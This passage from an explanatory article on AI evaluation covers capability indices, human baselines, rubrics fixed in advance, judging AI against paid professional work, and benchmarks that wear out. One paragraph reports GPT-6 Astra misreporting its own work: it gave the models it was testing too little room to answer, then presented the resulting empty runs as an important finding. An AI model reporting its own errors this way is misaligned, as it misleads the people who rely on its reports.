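The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to AI benchmarks. Models that have taken several benchmarks link them, much as shared questions link two versions of an exam, so the index can compare models that took partly different tests. In the October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, for example, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index. That score is between those of GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5,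 released in April, which puts the model about six to seven months behind the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

A single scale works best if models that are better at one thing are also better at others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would pick the weaker model for the job.

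The scale can also change. Mantell and Stewart list the same two models at 169 and 166, two or three points higher than Lee does. Epoch presumably re-estimated the scores as it added results from more benchmarks. Readers should therefore compare models within one release of the index, since a small gap between scores from different releases may come from the re-estimation.

### Measuring what people can do

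A measured human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. The table gives made-up scores on a 100-question test about leases.

| People who took the test | Pay | Time | Chatbot allowed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General adults | Flat fee | 10 minutes | No | 48 |
| Paralegals | Flat fee | 10 minutes | No | 71 |
| Paralegals | Bonus for accuracy | 1 hour | No | 83 |
| Paralegals | Bonus for accuracy | 1 hour | Yes | 91 |

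A developer whose AI scores 78 could claim that it beats paralegals and a critic could deny it, and each would be right about one row of the table. The number of paralegals tested also matters. If 30 take the test and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

A developer should choose the row that matches its claim. General adults are the right comparison for a tool that replaces a tenant's own reading of a lease, and well-paid paralegals with enough time are a better one for a tool that replaces a law firm's check. If paralegals already work with a chatbot, the last row shows what the firm would lose by removing the paralegals. Readers can judge the choice only if the developer publishes the test conditions, including the differences between the human and AI tests. Disclosing those differences is part of the 2025 STREAM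 standard.

The difficulty of the test can change the conclusion as much as the choice of people to compare against. In Mantell and Stewart's account of AI models playing the strategy video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 percent, while top human players win an estimated 85 percent. That baseline covers only the best players, so we cannot use it to judge whether the models play better than an ordinary fan.

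Access to AI is becoming the hardest condition to control. People who take a test online may secretly use a chatbot, in which case the "human" score partly measures AI. Supervising them helps, but METR found that many developers no longer want to work without AI, even for pay, and those who agree may be out of practice. An organization that will need an unaided baseline in 2028 would be better off collecting it now and recording the exact questions and conditions, so that it can give later models the same test.

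### Writing the criteria down first

Judges can also fix their standard by writing it down before they see the work. Tim Schipper did this before scoring eight reports from an AI safety hackathon in September 2026. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes four precautions:

- copying the organizers' scoring guide word for word;
- asking the same questions of every report, with each question counting toward only one score;
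- noting which failings ruled out a given score, such as never mentioning the work's limitations;
- writing one sentence for each report that explained its score.

Schipper then ran a short program that compared the first four reports with the last four. The average score for presentation had risen from 2.50 to 3.25 out of 5. Schipper reread the early reports and decided that two of the four scores had been too harsh.

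The case shows that a written guide does not prevent drift, but it is only an anecdote. The rise is three extra points in total across four reports, and chance or better reports could easily have produced it. Schipper also reread only the early reports, already suspecting that their scores were too low. Having judges read the reports in different random orders would be a much better test, because differences in quality between the early and late reports would then balance out.

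The wording of a criterion also affects whether the standard stays fixed. In the hackathon's guide, a 3 meant what a competent team could be expected to do in a weekend. A competent team can do more in a weekend each year as its AI tools improve, so the standard for a 3 will rise even if nobody edits the guide. A criterion such as "States the date by which the tenant must give notice" is more stable than "competent".

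Varadhan and colleagues tested detailed criteria in another version of MUSHRA. Listeners counted pronunciation mistakes, unnatural pauses, skipped words and other faults, and rated qualities such as liveliness. A formula then combined the counts and ratings into one score. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43 percent in Hindi and 53 percent in Tamil, which suggests listeners had previously disagreed partly because they were paying attention to different things.

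Some of that agreement may come from the formula. It also raised the score of the deliberately poor Tamil sample from 20 to 45, which narrowed its gap to the human recording by about a quarter. Compressing the scores reduces their spread even if listeners agree no better than before. The formula also builds in the researchers' own view of how much a skipped word matters compared with a flat rhythm.

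Writing things down in advance works for expectations too, as the dated forecasts of AI progress showed.

### Judging AI by the standard for paid work

Evaluators can use a standard that already exists outside AI instead of inventing criteria. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

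The best rate was 2.5 percent when the index was released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later rates of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The evaluators could see the professional's work each time, so they did not have to rely on memory of earlier AI. However, the newer models also ran in better supporting software, so the rise cannot be credited to the models alone.

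It is also unclear what rate would count as human-level. If evaluators compared a second professional's work with the first's, they would surely prefer the first's on some projects. The second professional might score 60 percent, and an AI that reached 60 percent would then already match a typical freelancer. The only way to find out is to have some professionals repeat the projects.

Epoch AI judges AI by the standard it applies to its own staff. The researcher Anson Ho proposed the idea in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which suggests picking tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly checking how well AI does them. Ho called this evaluation subjective and wanted more like it because conventional benchmarks were running into the same limits.

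Mantell and Stewart explain that, for the expanded version, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centers. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Staff graded the work against a rubric of things they would expect from a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

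Epoch repeated the grading in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead the capabilities index, which combines benchmarks.

Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be passing the easier items, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. October's top score of 65 percent therefore does not mean that a model can do 65 percent of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs returned nothing, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who noticed that mistake would have sent the report back, however many other items it passed.

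One weakness of this approach is that the standard belongs to one small organization, and a newspaper or an architect's office would write different rubrics. Another is that Epoch's staff use AI every day, so their standard for an acceptable chart could rise too. Epoch could check for this by having its graders rescore some saved work each time, and by hiding employees' first drafts among the AI's work. If those drafts met only 85 percent of the rubric items, 85 percent would be a fairer target for a model with one attempt.

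### When a fixed standard wears out

References that are useful today will eventually be too easy. Epoch removed a basic chart task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing the task makes sense, but it changes the average. If a model averages 65 percent on 11 tasks and gets 100 percent on a twelfth, dropping the twelfth lowers its average from 68 to 65 percent although the model hasn't changed.

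Comparisons with an old model similarly become less sensitive as products improve. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, a product that wins half of its comparisons will win two-thirds of them after improving by 120 points. If it already wins 99 percent, the same improvement raises that to only 99.5 percent, and few companies collect enough votes to detect the difference.

Before this happens, evaluators can replace a reference by first running the new one alongside it for a while, as the Blizzard organizers did when they kept two benchmarks and added a third. But each replacement adds some error. If a typical replacement is off by 2 points in a random direction, the total error after four will typically be 4 points.

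Public references can also leak into training data, and developers sometimes train their models for a particular test. Slay the Spire is almost ten years old, so the models may have learned its strategies from online writing about it. Epoch's researchers therefore tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026, as well. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17 percent in the original. The sequel is easier at that setting, but the result suggests that the models weren't relying only on what they had learned about the old game. A company can keep its saved questions private, though it still has to send them to any outside model it tests.

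Keeping a test fixed does not correct its flaws, so repeating a flawed test every year produces consistently wrong results. In October 2026, Epoch reviewed the quality of several benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.

Even a good test can stop resembling what people do. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, members of its benchmarking team argue that running out of hard questions is less alarming than it seems, but they also discuss the gap between benchmarks and real work. In 2023, our tenant wanted an explanation of one clause. In 2026, the tenant might want an assistant to find the notice date, write to the landlord and follow up if nobody replies. The standard is higher because the tenant now needs more help, so it isn't a bias to correct.

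An evaluator can cover both by reporting two scores. One uses the original questions and criteria, and the other uses ones that the evaluator updates every year. Suppose a lease assistant had these results.

| Standard | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 2023 questions and criteria | 70% | 94% |
| Current: each year's questions and criteria | 70% | 72% |

A buyer who saw only the second row might think the assistant had barely improved in three years. The company might not understand why so many tenants are still dissatisfied if it saw only the first row. If the current score fell to 65 percent in 2027 while the fixed score stayed at 94, the company should look first at what tenants have started asking for.
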